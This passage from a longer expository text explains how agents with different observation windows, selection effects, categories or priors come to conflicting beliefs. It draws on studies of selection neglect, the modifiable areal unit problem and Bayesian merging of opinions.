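A window can also be systematically biased. Suppose one agent looks at a shaded part of the field, where a cell appears black with probability 0.7 if the field is mostly black and 0.5 if it is mostly white. The other looks at a sunlit part, where the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3. If both assume the usual 0.6 and 0.4, they lean towards opposite colours 50% of the time, and in 84% of those conflicts the agent looking at the shaded part leans towards black.

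An agent who knows about the shade can correct for it. A black cell then multiplies her odds that the field is mostly black by only 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, while a white cell multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Three black cells and two white ones would normally suggest a mostly black field, but now they leave her at almost 50%. If both agents make this correction, strong conflict falls from 10% to 1%. They still lean opposite ways 48% of the time because the correction removes the bias but not the noise, though many of those leanings are now very slight.

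The effect is greater when the colour of a cell determines whether an agent sees it. Suppose two agents look at the same five cells, but one sees only the black cells and the other only the white ones. If three cells are black and two are white, and each agent ignores the cells she can't see, the first gives a 77% probability that the field is mostly black and the second gives 31%. Agents who reason this way favour opposite conclusions whenever the five cells include both colours, which is 91% of the time.

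If the agents know how many cells there are and how the selection works, they never disagree, because they can infer the colors of the cells they don't see. The first agent infers that its two missing cells are white, the second infers that its three missing cells are black, and both arrive at 60%.

### Do people allow for what they don't see?

People often fail to make this inference even when they know the selection rule. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant first saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed her all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 she had guessed. If fewer than three were on that side, it added numbers from the other side to make three. She estimated the average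 and earned more for a more accurate answer.

Participants had to answer questions about the rule correctly before they could start, so they knew enough to correct for its effect. Someone who had guessed "above" could infer that each missing number was below 100 and therefore 70 on average. In a control condition, the computer displayed a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing number, so participants had the same information without having to infer it.

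In one round the first number was 150, and participants who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The average of the visible numbers is 130, but counting the two missing numbers as 70 each gives 110, which happened to be the true answer. The 38 people in the control condition estimated 109.8 on average. The 74 who had to infer the missing numbers estimated 119.4 on average, almost halfway from 110 to the 130 that someone who ignored the missing numbers would estimate.

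Enke expressed this as a neglect score, where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the average of the visible numbers. Over eight rounds, the selection raised the score by 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the statistical method. This average effect combines two kinds of participant. About half followed a stable rule, and 87% of these either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely.

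Two people of the second kind can reach conflicting conclusions from the same six numbers. Suppose the computer draws each possible number once (50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150), so the true average is 100. One person first sees 150, guesses "above" and then sees 110, 130 and, say, 70, which gives her an average of 115. The other first sees 50, guesses "below" and then sees 70, 90 and, say, 130, for an average of 85. Each average is on the same side of 100 as the first number that person happened to see. Both would get exactly 100 if the first person counted each of her two missing numbers as 70 and the other counted each of theirs as 130.

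Enke tested whether participants neglected the missing numbers because the arithmetic was too hard or because the numbers didn't come to mind. A hint to pay attention to the numbers not on the screen reduced the median neglect score from 0.50 to 0.10 and the mean from 0.50 to 0.30. Neglect also fell when the calculation was simpler but the inference about the missing numbers was equally hard. Both results suggest that many participants could make the correction but didn't think of it. Some still failed to make it after the hint, so not thinking of it doesn't explain all of the neglect. Feedback on earlier rounds made no detectable difference.

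The findings held up when Enke repeated the main condition with 75 new participants, and earlier experiments with fifteen draws instead of six had produced the same pattern. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) also found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' results. The neglect was weaker when people's information was more correlated.

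López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, found a case in which people did correct for selection. Each participant had an urn in which 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and showed every red one but each blue one only 10% of the time. The 62 participants who knew this rule guessed the 60% urn 31% of the time, close to the correct share of one third. Another 62, who knew that some balls were missing but did not know the rule, guessed it 53% of the time. A third group of 62, who had no warning, guessed it 57% of the time.

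Telling people only that their evidence was incomplete therefore helped very little. Participants' confidence rose over the ten rounds in all three groups, even though many saw far more red balls than random draws from any of the urns would plausibly produce. Enke's participants knew the selection rule and still neglected it, but their calculation was harder. Together the experiments suggest that people correct for selection when they know the rule and can apply it easily.

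In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) had 1,261 Americans read about a school that was running out of water and might merge with another. One group read three arguments for merging, another read three arguments against, and a control group read all six. In the control group, 55% recommended merging. The share was 33 percentage points higher among those who read only the arguments for merging and 32 points lower among those who read only the arguments against.

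Participants with half the arguments considered their information just as adequate as the controls did. They were also more confident, averaging 71 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 for the controls. After some of them read the missing arguments, those in both groups recommended a merger about as often as the controls. This suggests that the original split came mainly from the windows. The adequacy and confidence ratings also show that feeling well informed is a poor guide to how much of the evidence an agent has seen.

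Agents can create the selection themselves by choosing where to look. In *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment for police officers in which a patrol may catch a crime, but officers never see crime in a district they don't patrol. An officer who forgets this counts every shift without a patrol as a shift without crime. Suppose that patrols catch a crime half the time in each of two districts, and that an officer patrols the first on 27 shifts out of 36 and the second on the other nine. If the officer neglects the selection completely, the crime rate will seem to be about 38% in the first district and 13% in the second. A colleague with the opposite schedule would reach the opposite conclusion, and each would have a reason to keep patrolling the district they considered worse.

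### Redrawing the noise and swapping the windows

Two tests can help identify which of these causes produced a particular conflict. The first is to redraw the noise while keeping the global state and the windows fixed. In a simulation, this means generating new fields of the same kind and having each agent observe the same positions as before. People can approximate this with new data from the same sources, such as next month's house sales in the same two towns, provided the national trend hasn't changed.

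The direction of the conflicts is more useful than their number for telling the effect of different windows from noise. In the five-cell example, redrawing produces opposite leanings 43% of the time, and each agent is equally likely to be the one who leans towards black. With the shaded and sunlit windows, the rate is 50%, which is hard to tell from 43% in a small number of trials, but the agent in the shade leans towards black in 84% of the conflicts. If noise alone were responsible, nine or more out of ten conflicts would go in the same direction only about 2% of the time.

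A consistent direction means that something other than noise separates the agents. It could be a difference between their windows or between the agents themselves, such as their priors or how they interpret signals. The second test is to swap the windows, so that each agent starts again from her prior and looks at what the other saw. The agents will trade opinions if the windows caused the conflict, and will keep their original opinions if the cause lies with the agents themselves.

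Often both contribute, and log-odds make it possible to separate them. Suppose that one agent reaches log-odds of 1.2 from her own window, or 77%, and the other reaches −0.4 from his, or 40%. The gap is 1.6. After the swap she is at 0 and he is at 0.8, so the gap is now −0.8. The two parts are:

agents' part = (gap before + gap after) / 2 = (1.6 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.4

windows' part = (gap before − gap after) / 2 = (1.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 1.2

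Three quarters of the original gap comes from what the agents saw. The rest looks like a difference in priors, because she is 0.4 above him whichever window they both use. If that difference changed with the window, it would suggest that they weigh the same signals differently.

Each agent has to keep its own sensors during the swap, or sensor faults will move along with the windows. If the agents' share of the conflict turns out to be large, a second swap, this time of sensors, can show whether a faulty sensor is responsible. The window swap also has to pass on the signals themselves, because a summary such as "mostly black" would add the effects of coarse-graining to those of the window.

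## Checking what coarse-graining adds

A summary such as "mostly black" can create a conflict on its own. To isolate this effect, suppose two agents see the whole environment, make no errors and share a prior, so they differ only in how they summarise it.

### Rows and columns

The environment is a grid of nine cells, where 1 is black and 0 is white:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
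| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents start by considering all 512 possible grids equally likely, and they want to know whether most cells are black. Agent A sees only the majority colour of each row (black, black, white). Agent B sees only the majority colour of each column (black, white, white).

A row with a black majority has two black cells, in one of three arrangements, or three black cells. A row with a white majority has one black cell, in one of three arrangements, or none. That makes four possible patterns for each row, so A is left with 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 grids. The two black rows contain at least four black cells between them, so the total falls short of five only if each has exactly two and the third row has none. This is true of 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 grids. A's probability of a black majority is therefore

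(64 − 9) / 64 = 55/64, or about 0.86

B is also left with 64 grids. A grid reaches five black cells only if its black column has three and each white column has one, which is true of 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 grids. B's probability is 9/64, or about 0.14.

The grid has four black cells, so it is mostly white and B leans the right way. But A reasoned just as well. If the bottom-left cell had been black, both agents would have perceived the same colours, and A would have leaned the right way instead.

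Conflicts of this kind occur in 72 of the 512 grids, or 14%. In all of them, one agent is at 86% and the other at 14%.

Suppose the agents now tell each other their block colours. Only four grids fit both reports:

| Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Black cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 101 | 000 | 4 |
| 101 | 110 | 000 | 4 |
| 110 | 101 | 100 | 5 |
| 101 | 110 | 100 | 5 |

Two of the four are mostly black, so both agents move to exactly 1/2. They now agree, but each is less confident than before. The answer depends on the bottom-left cell, and neither agent can work out its colour, because the third row is mostly white and the first column mostly black either way. The same exchange ends at 1/2 in all 72 grids where the agents conflict.

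The theory of partitions explains why neither agent should simply defer to the other. *What Is a Macrostate?* (Shalizi and Moore, 2003) calls one partition *finer* than another if it only splits the other's cells into smaller ones. An agent with the finer partition already knows everything the other could report, so the other should adopt its belief. The row and column partitions are *incomparable* because they differ and neither is finer. Each agent can therefore learn something from the other, like Ann and Ben in the burning house.

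### Taking categories at face value

A and B allowed for the detail they couldn't see. Suppose instead that A treats a mostly black row as entirely black and a mostly white row as entirely white. A then takes the grid to be 111, 111, 000 and is certain that it is mostly black. If B treats the columns the same way, B takes every row to be 100 and is certain that the grid is mostly white.

These certainties contradict each other, again because of false evidence. Row 1 is only mostly black, so the statement "row 1 is black" is false.

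The agents can expose the mistake by exchanging block colours. If every row had a single colour, all three columns would look the same, but B perceived one black column and two white ones. No grid fits both reports taken literally, so at least one agent must have misread its categories. Careful agents with the same block colours would still have four possible grids and would settle on 1/2.

### The modifiable areal unit problem

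Geographers often have to draw conclusions from data grouped into districts, and the conclusions can depend on where the boundaries lie, which is called the modifiable areal unit problem. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, credits Gehlke and Biehl (1934) with discovering the problem and Openshaw and Taylor (1979) with naming it. He divides it into a *scale effect*, which appears when small units merge into larger ones, and a *zoning effect*, which appears when the boundaries move but the number of units stays about the same.

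An invented example with four equal-sized towns shows how the zoning effect can produce opposite conclusions. Each town's first figure is the share of residents who are elderly, and its second is the Republican share of the vote.

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| North | 11%, 40% | 10%, 50% |
| South | 13%, 45% | 12%, 55% |

Across the four towns, age and Republican vote are uncorrelated. Two analysts have exact figures for the whole region but divide it differently. One compares north and south. The south is older (12.5% against 10.5%) and more Republican (50% against 45%), so she concludes that older places vote Republican. The other compares west and east. The west is older (12% against 11%) but less Republican (42.5% against 52.5%), so he concludes the opposite.

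*A Million or so Correlation Coefficients* (Openshaw and Taylor, 1979) compares correlations between the elderly share of the population and the Republican vote under different groupings of Iowa's 99 counties. The correlation was 0.35 across the individual counties and 0.27 when they were combined into six congressional districts. It was 0.48 for six districts proposed by the Republicans, 0.63 for six proposed by the Democrats, and 0.86 for six areas based on how urban or rural the counties were.

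They then looked for the most extreme correlations that regrouping could produce. For many of the zone counts, correlations ranged from −0.999 to 0.999. Even with 72 zones, the range was −0.579 to 0.927. Some of these groupings may be too oddly shaped, or too uneven in population, for anyone to use.

Random groupings better show how often the choice of grouping would matter. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* describes a simulation that generated artificial data on the map of Iowa. The data had the same starting correlation of 0.3466, and neighbouring counties tended to have similar values. In one of the simulation's more extreme cases, 1,000 random groupings into 45 zones gave correlations from 0.15 to 0.49. With ten zones, the correlations ranged from −0.76 to 0.90, averaging 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.26.

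The correlations were roughly normally distributed, so about a fifth of the ten-zone groupings would give a negative correlation. Two analysts who each picked a grouping at random would get correlations of opposite sign about 31% of the time.

Wong explains the scale effect as a result of averaging: merging units smooths out any differences between them. In Washington, D.C., the share of non-white residents varied slightly less among 188 census tracts than among the 433 block groups inside them. Correlations usually rise when units merge. The correlation between the numbers of white residents and elderly residents was 0.28 for block groups and 0.32 for tracts.

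Regrouping affects averages less than correlations. In simulations, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) found that it had no substantive effect on means but clearly changed variances, by an amount that depended on how alike neighbouring places were. A mean can still be misleading if the analyst ignores the sizes of the units. Washington was 69% non-white, but Wong found an average of 56% across its 27 zip code areas, because the average counted each area equally, regardless of population. Someone who knew each area's population could correct this. A and B can't make a similar correction, because a majority colour doesn't show how large the majority was.

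More recent work has found the problem in political science. *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* (Lee, Rogers and Soifer, 2025) compared population density with the Democratic vote in 2020. Across congressional districts, the correlation was nearly perfect and positive in Minnesota and Louisiana, but nearly perfect and negative in Idaho. The Idaho result means little, since the state has only two districts and two points always lie on a straight line. But correlations elsewhere also varied widely with the choice of unit, including when the units were counties, whose borders politicians don't currently redraw.

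Lee and colleagues also reanalysed a study of the Brexit referendum that had linked support for leaving the European Union to economic hardship and immigration. When they replaced its regions with the larger ones common in related research, areas with more immigrant arrivals showed less support for leaving. In some models, the link with their measure of hardship was no longer statistically significant.

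To see how often such changes happen, they simulated events on a grid of 10,000 locations and grouped the locations into square blocks of different sizes and positions. In one setting, a variable had a significant negative association with the outcome at individual locations but a significant positive one in most of the groupings. In about a third of the pairs of groupings they compared in that setting, the association was significant in one grouping but not the other.

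An analyst can also misread grouped data by using it to draw conclusions about individuals, an error known as the *ecological fallacy*. In the four-town example, the older half of the region votes Republican, but the north–south figures do not show that elderly people do. Treating a mostly black row as entirely black is a similar mistake, because it also attributes a property of the group to each of its members.

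### Thresholds and time bins

Shalizi and Moore treat any probe of limited precision as a partition of the system's possible states. A firing threshold is the simplest case because it divides those states into only two cells.

Suppose a light has one of ten equally likely intensities, from 1 to 10, and counts as bright from 6 upwards. Two sensors receive the same light and never misfire. One fires at 4 or more and the other at 8 or more. If the intensity is 5, the first sensor fires, so an agent relying on it can infer only that the intensity is between 4 and 10. Five of those seven intensities are bright, so the agent gives "bright" a probability of 71%. The second sensor does not fire, so an agent relying on it can infer only that the intensity is between 1 and 7. Two of those seven are bright, so this agent gives "bright" a probability of 29%.

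The two agents lean opposite ways whenever the intensity is from 4 to 7, which is 40% of the time. If they exchange reports, they are left with those four levels. Two of the four are bright, so both agents move to 1/2. The grid gave the same result, although here the categories come from the sensors. Shafee's firing thresholds, which vary slightly from person to person, could therefore produce opposite leanings without any fluctuation in the signal.

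Different thresholds also help when agents pool their evidence. Two sensors that both fire at 4 never disagree, but the second adds no information. Nine sensors with thresholds from 2 to 10 would together give the exact intensity, even though each can only fire or stay silent.

Time bins group moments in the same way. Suppose a flash occurs at 90 milliseconds and a click at 110, and two recorders each note which 100-millisecond bin each event falls in. The first recorder's bins start at 0, 100 and 200, so the flash and the click fall in successive bins. The second recorder's bins start at −50, 50 and 150, so both events fall in the same bin. An agent who takes the second record at face value will say the events happened together, while an agent with the first record knows the flash came first. An agent who allows for the bin width would conclude from the second record only that the events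 were less than 100 milliseconds apart.

How long an agent observes something can also determine what kind of thing it seems to be. As a rough illustration, Shalizi and Moore note that ordinary glass is brittle under brief stress but effectively liquid under stress that lasts long enough. Two people who tested it over very different periods could describe it in opposite terms. If each specified the time-scale, both would be right and they would no longer disagree.

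### What makes some categories better than others

The grid example gives no reason to prefer rows to columns. Physicists face a similar choice when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of the position and speed of every molecule. Each set of values for such large-scale variables is a *macrostate*, which groups a huge number of detailed states.

Shalizi and Moore propose that good macrostates should predict their own future. They start with whatever an observer can measure and consider the whole history of measurements. Two histories belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for everything that the observer might measure later:

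P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2)

This rule splits a category when doing so improves prediction, and merges categories when doing so makes prediction no worse. For example, suppose a signal light goes from green to amber to red, then back through amber to green. An observer who sees only amber can't tell whether red or green comes next, so the observer has to split "amber" into "amber after green" and "amber after red". If green came in two shades that were no help in predicting the next color, the observer could merge them.

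The resulting states are *Markovian*, meaning that the current state contains everything in the past that helps predict the next one. Shalizi and Moore prove that these are the coarsest states that predict the observer's measurements as well as the full history does. The observer chooses the measurements, and the system's behaviour then determines the states.

Categories can be much coarser than the underlying detail and still predict efficiently. Shalizi and Moore estimate that describing the internal energy of a cubic centimetre of argon takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9, or 87%, carry information about the future when time advances in millisecond steps. For a complete description of the molecules, using nanosecond steps, the share is only about half. They note that the energy description's advantage would be even larger if the time steps were equal.

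Their criterion can be used to choose between rows and columns once the grid changes over time. Suppose every cell takes the majority colour of its row at the next step. The grid becomes 111, 111, 000 and then stays that way. A can predict this exactly from its categories. B will next see three black columns, but given what B has seen, the probability of that was only 12/64, or 19%. If cells took the majority colour of their column instead, B could predict perfectly from its categories and A could not.

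Categories that predict well can still mislead about the present. The grid is mostly white now, but under the row rule it is about to become mostly black. A can predict the next grid with certainty but leans towards the wrong colour for the current one. If the agents disagree about the grid's current colour, the better predictive power of A's categories is no reason to side with A.

This is one form of a broader objection, that different purposes call for different variables. Shalizi and Moore largely accept it, writing that "Nature has no preferred questions". A description of a fluid by its local densities and another by its overall averages can both be accurate, because we use them to answer different questions. Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó describe macrostates as "objective but observer-relative". Which states an observer can tell apart is a matter of fact, but it varies between observers.

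*Macroscopic states and operations* (Bai, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025) instead defines macroscopic states as those that someone can infer from the outcomes of large-scale measurements alone. This definition doesn't involve prediction. It is closer to what A and B need, because they want to know what their observations imply about the grid as it is.

In political science, Lee and colleagues argue that the research question should determine the unit of analysis. For example, some studies of drug violence in Mexico ask whether homicides depend on which party controls the municipality. Those studies should count homicides by municipality because the suspected cause varies at that level. Smaller units would split each municipality into parts with the same government, and treating those parts as separate cases could make chance differences look like an effect.

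Agents who disagree should first agree on which question they are trying to answer. If one wants to know the present state and the other wants to predict the next one, they may need different categories and have no real conflict. If they are asking the same question, they can compare categories by how much each reveals about the answer.

### The refinement test

We can check whether coarse-graining caused a conflict by giving one agent finer categories for the same observations, while keeping the window, signal and prior fixed, and seeing whether the conflict disappears. In the grid example, A could count the black cells in each row instead of noting only the majority colour. The counts are 2, 2 and 0, so A's probability of a black majority falls from 86% to zero. B's probability stays at 14%, so both agents now lean towards white.

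Even a small refinement may remove the conflict. If A learned only to distinguish an all-white row from a row with one black cell, the probability would fall to 7/16, or 44%. A would still be unsure, but the agents would no longer lean opposite ways.

The test's result depends on which agent gets the finer categories. If B counts the cells in each column while A still sees only majority colours, B's probability falls from 14% to zero and A's stays at 86%. The gap widens from 72 to 86 percentage points, even though coarse-graining alone caused the conflict. The test should therefore refine each agent's categories separately, then both together.

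The check should also cover more than one case if possible. Over all 512 grids, having A count cells reduces the number of conflicts only from 72 to 54. It removes the 36 conflicts in which A was wrong, but creates 18 new ones in grids where both agents were wrong before. In the grid 110, 110, 000, for example, both agents initially give a black majority a probability of 86%. They disagree once A counts the cells and finds only four black ones. If both agents count, they never conflict.

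With people, the test can simply be to ask for the figures behind a verdict. The brother who remembers that prices "went down" could look up by how much. If the detail no longer exists, as when a sensor has recorded only that it fired, the agent has to observe again with a finer instrument before the state changes. If the first light sensor had a second threshold at 6, it would show that the intensity is 4 or 5, and so not bright.

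The equivalent check for grouped statistics is to repeat the analysis with smaller units and with different boundaries. In the four-town example, both analysts would find a correlation of zero if they used individual towns as the units. Wong recommends running the same analysis on several sets of units and reporting the range of results. Lee and colleagues add that testing a single alternative is a weak check when many units are plausible, and that researchers should first use their theory to rule out as many units as they can.

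If the conflict remains when both agents have the finest detail available, coarse-graining of their signals alone does not explain it. The agents may still differ in their windows, noise or priors, or both may be leaving out a variable that refining their existing categories would not reveal.

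## Finding out whether more observation would end the conflict

More observation would resolve some conflicts between two agents, but others would persist however long the agents observed. We can often tell which kind a conflict is before collecting more data.

### Can each agent tell the states apart?

A global state is *identifiable* from a window if unlimited observation through that window would single it out. In a signal model, comparing the rows of the agent's table shows whether this is possible. If two states have different rows, they produce signals with different long-run frequencies, and an agent who knows the table can eventually tell them apart. If the rows are the same, each signal has the same probability in both states, so updating by Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them.

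The siblings' market is identifiable because prices go up in 60% of towns when the market is rising and in 40% when it is falling. The speed of learning depends on how much the rows differ. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives for two-valued signals as:

D = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

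D is the average amount that one observation adds to the log-odds of the true state, where p is the probability of a signal in the true state and q is its probability in the other state. For the towns, D is 0.081. An agent who starts at even odds therefore needs about 57 independent towns, on average, to reach 99% confidence, which corresponds to log-odds of 4.6. If the shares were 51% and 49%, she would need about a hundred times as many. The divergence adds up over independent signals, so an agent with two independent sources learns at the sum of their rates.

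The chance of error falls exponentially. After n independent towns, an agent leans the wrong way with a probability of at most

(2 × √(0.6 × 0.4))ⁿ ≈ 0.98ⁿ

The exact figures are lower, at about 2% after 101 towns, 0.2% after 201 and 0.02% after 301. These figures assume the towns are independent, so adding more from the same region helps much less.

Ben, in the attic of the burning house, sees the same thing whether or not there is a fire in the kitchen. As long as the fire stays there, he will still put the probability of a fire at 25% after an hour of watching, while Ann remains certain. To find out, he has to move or use an instrument that responds to something other than what he can see.

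An agent can also be unable to distinguish states because she doesn't understand her sensor. In the field of black and white cells, for example, she might not know whether she is looking at the shaded or the sunlit part. If she sees 50% black cells in the long run, she can't tell whether the field is mostly white and in the shade or mostly black and in the sun. Observing a million more cells would let her measure the 50% more precisely, but it wouldn't help her decide between the two.

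### Why different priors often stop mattering

So far the agents have shared a prior. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic argument that agents with different priors will also come to agree. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, summarise it as the claim that a Bayesian who gives the truth some probability will eventually learn it if the signals are informative.

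Suppose the sister starts out 90% confident of a rising market and her brother 10%, which gives them log-odds of 2.2 and −2.2. Both then read the same list of 100 towns, 60 of which went up. Each rise adds 0.41 to both siblings' log-odds and each fall subtracts 0.41, so both move up by 8.1. She is now 99.997% confident and he is 99.7% confident. Their log-odds still differ by 4.4 and always will, but the gap in probability has shrunk from 80 percentage points to less than half a point.

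Agents don't need to make the same observations for their beliefs to converge. If the state is identifiable from each agent's view alone, each agent's log-odds move towards the truth at a rate that depends on its view.

However, the argument assumes that the agents know the signal table for certain. Suppose that 90% of the towns in a list of a thousand went up. Under the siblings' table, this is extremely improbable in either kind of market. Yet both siblings would become practically certain that the market was rising, attribute the excess to luck and keep predicting that 60% of the remaining towns would rise. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that real people would start to doubt their model.

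### What Blackwell and Dubins proved

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result in 1962, which covers agents who are unsure of the signal frequencies. Let P and Q be two agents' probabilities for everything they might ever observe. Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P if Q gives zero probability to every event to which P gives zero. If this holds, and the agents see the same data, then with probability one according to Q their forecasts *merge*:

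largest difference between P(event | data) and Q(event | data) → 0

The maximum is over all events in the entire future, however complicated. If absolute continuity also holds in the other direction, the agents agree on what is impossible, and both expect their beliefs to merge.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem by following the ratio between the probabilities that the two agents assigned to the data so far. Under the theorem's assumption, this ratio settles to a positive, finite number. If the agents continued to make different forecasts, new data would keep changing the ratio. Once it settles, their forecasts must be nearly the same.

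The lecture illustrates merging with a coin. One agent initially expects heads about 11% of the time and the other about 89%, but neither rules out any chance of heads strictly between 0 and 1. After 600 simulated flips of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their probabilities for the next flip are about one percentage point apart. The largest difference between their probabilities for any future event falls more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23. Reaching 0.01 would take about 340,000 flips, by QuantEcon's approximation. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this coin, because both agents gave zero probability to a chance of exactly 65%, but a different theorem guarantees merging here.

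Without absolute continuity, agents' beliefs may never merge. If one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the other is certain of 40%, each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency that the other expects, so no finite run of flips can change either agent's mind.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that the assumption is stronger than it looks. It allows two agents to give an event probabilities of 99% and 1%, but not zero and one in a million. They also stress that "with probability one" describes the agents' own expectations. The agents are sure their beliefs will merge, but they could be wrong if they gave the actual sequence of data probability zero. Under a somewhat weaker assumption, Nielsen and Stewart prove that an agent must expect either consensus or polarisation. Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1996),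 in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, instead weaken the conclusion and study when agents' forecasts of only the near future converge.

Merging takes place in the long run, and shared evidence can increase disagreement before then. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two agents give a claim G probabilities of 10% and 90%. They are about to toss a coin that both consider fair and unrelated to G. Both give a probability of 50% to the claim that the coin and G "match", meaning that either G is true and the coin lands heads or G is false and it lands tails. The coin lands heads, so there is a match only if G is true, and their probabilities for a match become 10% and 90%. The toss has extended their existing disagreement about G to a claim on which they had agreed.

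Even when beliefs merge completely, the agents agree only about future observations, and they may care about the state behind those observations. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), an earlier version of their 2016 paper, gives the example of the debate over weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Two people could have made identical forecasts of the news about the weapons while disagreeing about whether they existed, which was the question that mattered.

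### When agents are slightly unsure what the signals mean

The 2016 paper examines how much this gap matters. The state is either A or B, and two agents with different priors watch the same endless sequence of *a* and *b* signals. Most signals should be *a* in state A and *b* in state B, but the agents are not quite sure of the proportions. Each agent has a probability distribution for the long-run share of *a* signals in each state, and neither rules out any share.

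With unlimited data, both agents learn the actual long-run share, ρ. From then on, the whole sequence is worth no more to them than that single number. Let f_A(ρ) be the density that an agent gave to the share ρ in state A, and f_B(ρ) the density she gave to it in state B. Her final probability for A is:

1 / (1 + (prior of B / prior of A) × R(ρ)), where R(ρ) = f_B(ρ) / f_A(ρ)

In Savage's version, R tends to zero or infinity, and the priors stop mattering. Here R is always positive and finite, so neither agent becomes certain and the priors always have some effect on their beliefs. Two agents with different priors or different densities will almost always end with different beliefs. The question is whether the difference is large enough to matter.

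Acemoglu and colleagues work through a case in which it is, adapted here to the siblings. Both read the same endless list of towns. The sister is 99% sure that the share of rising towns will be between 59.5% and 60.5% in a rising market, and between 39.5% and 40.5% in a falling one. She leaves the other 1% for any share at all. Her brother thinks the same way, but expects about 62% in a rising market and 38% in a falling one. She starts with a probability of two thirds for a rising market, and he starts with one third.

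Suppose the share turns out to be 60%. The sister considers this about ten thousand times more probable in a rising market than in a falling one, so she becomes 99.995% confident that the market is rising. Her brother had thought 60% very unlikely, but equally so in both kinds of market. R is therefore exactly 1 for him, so he concludes that the list is uninformative and stays at one third. The gap between them has grown from 33 percentage points to 67, even though they share unlimited data.

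Before reading anything, each sibling was about 99% sure of learning the truth and equally sure that the other would not learn it. Making the bands narrower and the 1% smaller makes them surer of both, as long as the bands don't overlap.

The paper's fragility theorem generalises the example. In any model where both agents are certain of the signal frequencies, one can add a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty that makes both almost sure of a lasting disagreement, whose size does not shrink as the uncertainty does. Each agent still stays confident in her own learning under any small uncertainty of this kind. Agreement is more fragile because each agent also has to be confident that the other will learn.

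The theorem shows that some small uncertainties have this effect, which is much weaker than showing that every small uncertainty does. If the siblings had the same bands, they would both learn and would agree. In the example, the sister would be nearly certain of a rising market if 60% of towns rose but would go back to her prior if 62% did, even though one would expect more rising towns to make her more confident.

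Acemoglu and colleagues defend this kind of reversal with the example of a university president deciding on a promotion. The candidate's department tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three articles by the candidate in that journal would impress her and five would impress her more, but 2,000 would make her doubt what the department said about the journal. The defence works for 2,000 articles, but hardly for a difference of two percentage points. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem in which additional a signals never count against A. In that version, lasting disagreement can still occur, but the agents are no longer almost sure that it will.

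### Thick and thin tails

How likely such disagreement is in practice depends on how an agent interprets an unexpected share of rising towns. Suppose the sister expects 90% of towns to rise in a rising market and 10% in a falling one, while the brother expects 60% and 40%. If 90% rise, the brother is surprised, because that is 30 points above what he expected in a rising market. But it is 50 points above what he expected in a falling one, so it should still favour a rising market. The strength of this evidence depends on the tails of his distribution, which describe how quickly probability falls as the share moves away from his expectation.

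In a distribution with thin tails, such as the normal distribution, the probability of a miss falls faster and faster as the miss gets larger. If the brother's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10 points, a miss of 50 points is about 3,000 times less probable than a miss of 30. If he started at even odds, he becomes 99.97% confident that the market is rising and agrees with his sister. The less uncertain he was about the frequencies, the stronger this effect is.

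With thick tails, the probability might fall only with the square of the distance. A miss of 50 points is then (30/50)², or 0.36, times as probable as a miss of 30, however small his original uncertainty was. He ends at 74% while his sister is nearly certain. They would disagree less if their expectations were closer. At 75% and 65%, for example, he would end at 94%.

Thick tails arise naturally when an agent is unsure about its own model. For example, a normal distribution with uncertain variance can become a thick-tailed t-distribution. Agents with thin or thick tails both use surprising data to decide between the states, but those with thick tails also use it to question how the signals work.

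Ruling out unexpected frequencies does not reliably avoid the problem. In another of the paper's examples, both agents are sure that at least 75% of signals are a in state A. In state B, one expects at least 75% to be b, and the other expects at least, say, 99%. If 75.5% of the signals are b, the first agent becomes certain of B. The second becomes certain of A, because a share of 24.5% for a is so improbable when at least 99% should be b that state A fits slightly better. They disagree because the second agent's model excluded the actual frequency.

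### Agreement in the middle

Agents who diverge in the long run may first agree for a long time. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the agents would agree in the model without uncertainty, then a small enough uncertainty lets their beliefs stay arbitrarily close for an arbitrarily long time before they diverge. A limited number of signals gives only coarse information about frequencies, which the agents interpret in nearly the same way, so the fine differences between their models begin to matter only later.

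How long this lasts depends on the case. The paper plots expected disagreement for agents like the siblings in the narrow-band example, with priors of two thirds and one third, and it falls at first, then rises and eventually approaches 5/9. When the agents knew the frequencies to about three decimal places, the rise became rapid after only about 30 observations. A real conflict may therefore last long enough for the long-run behavior to matter.

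Before collecting more data, it is worth asking each party how often they would expect the signals in each state, and what they would conclude if the frequency were different from what they expected. If one party says they would stop trusting the source, more data from it may not settle the conflict.
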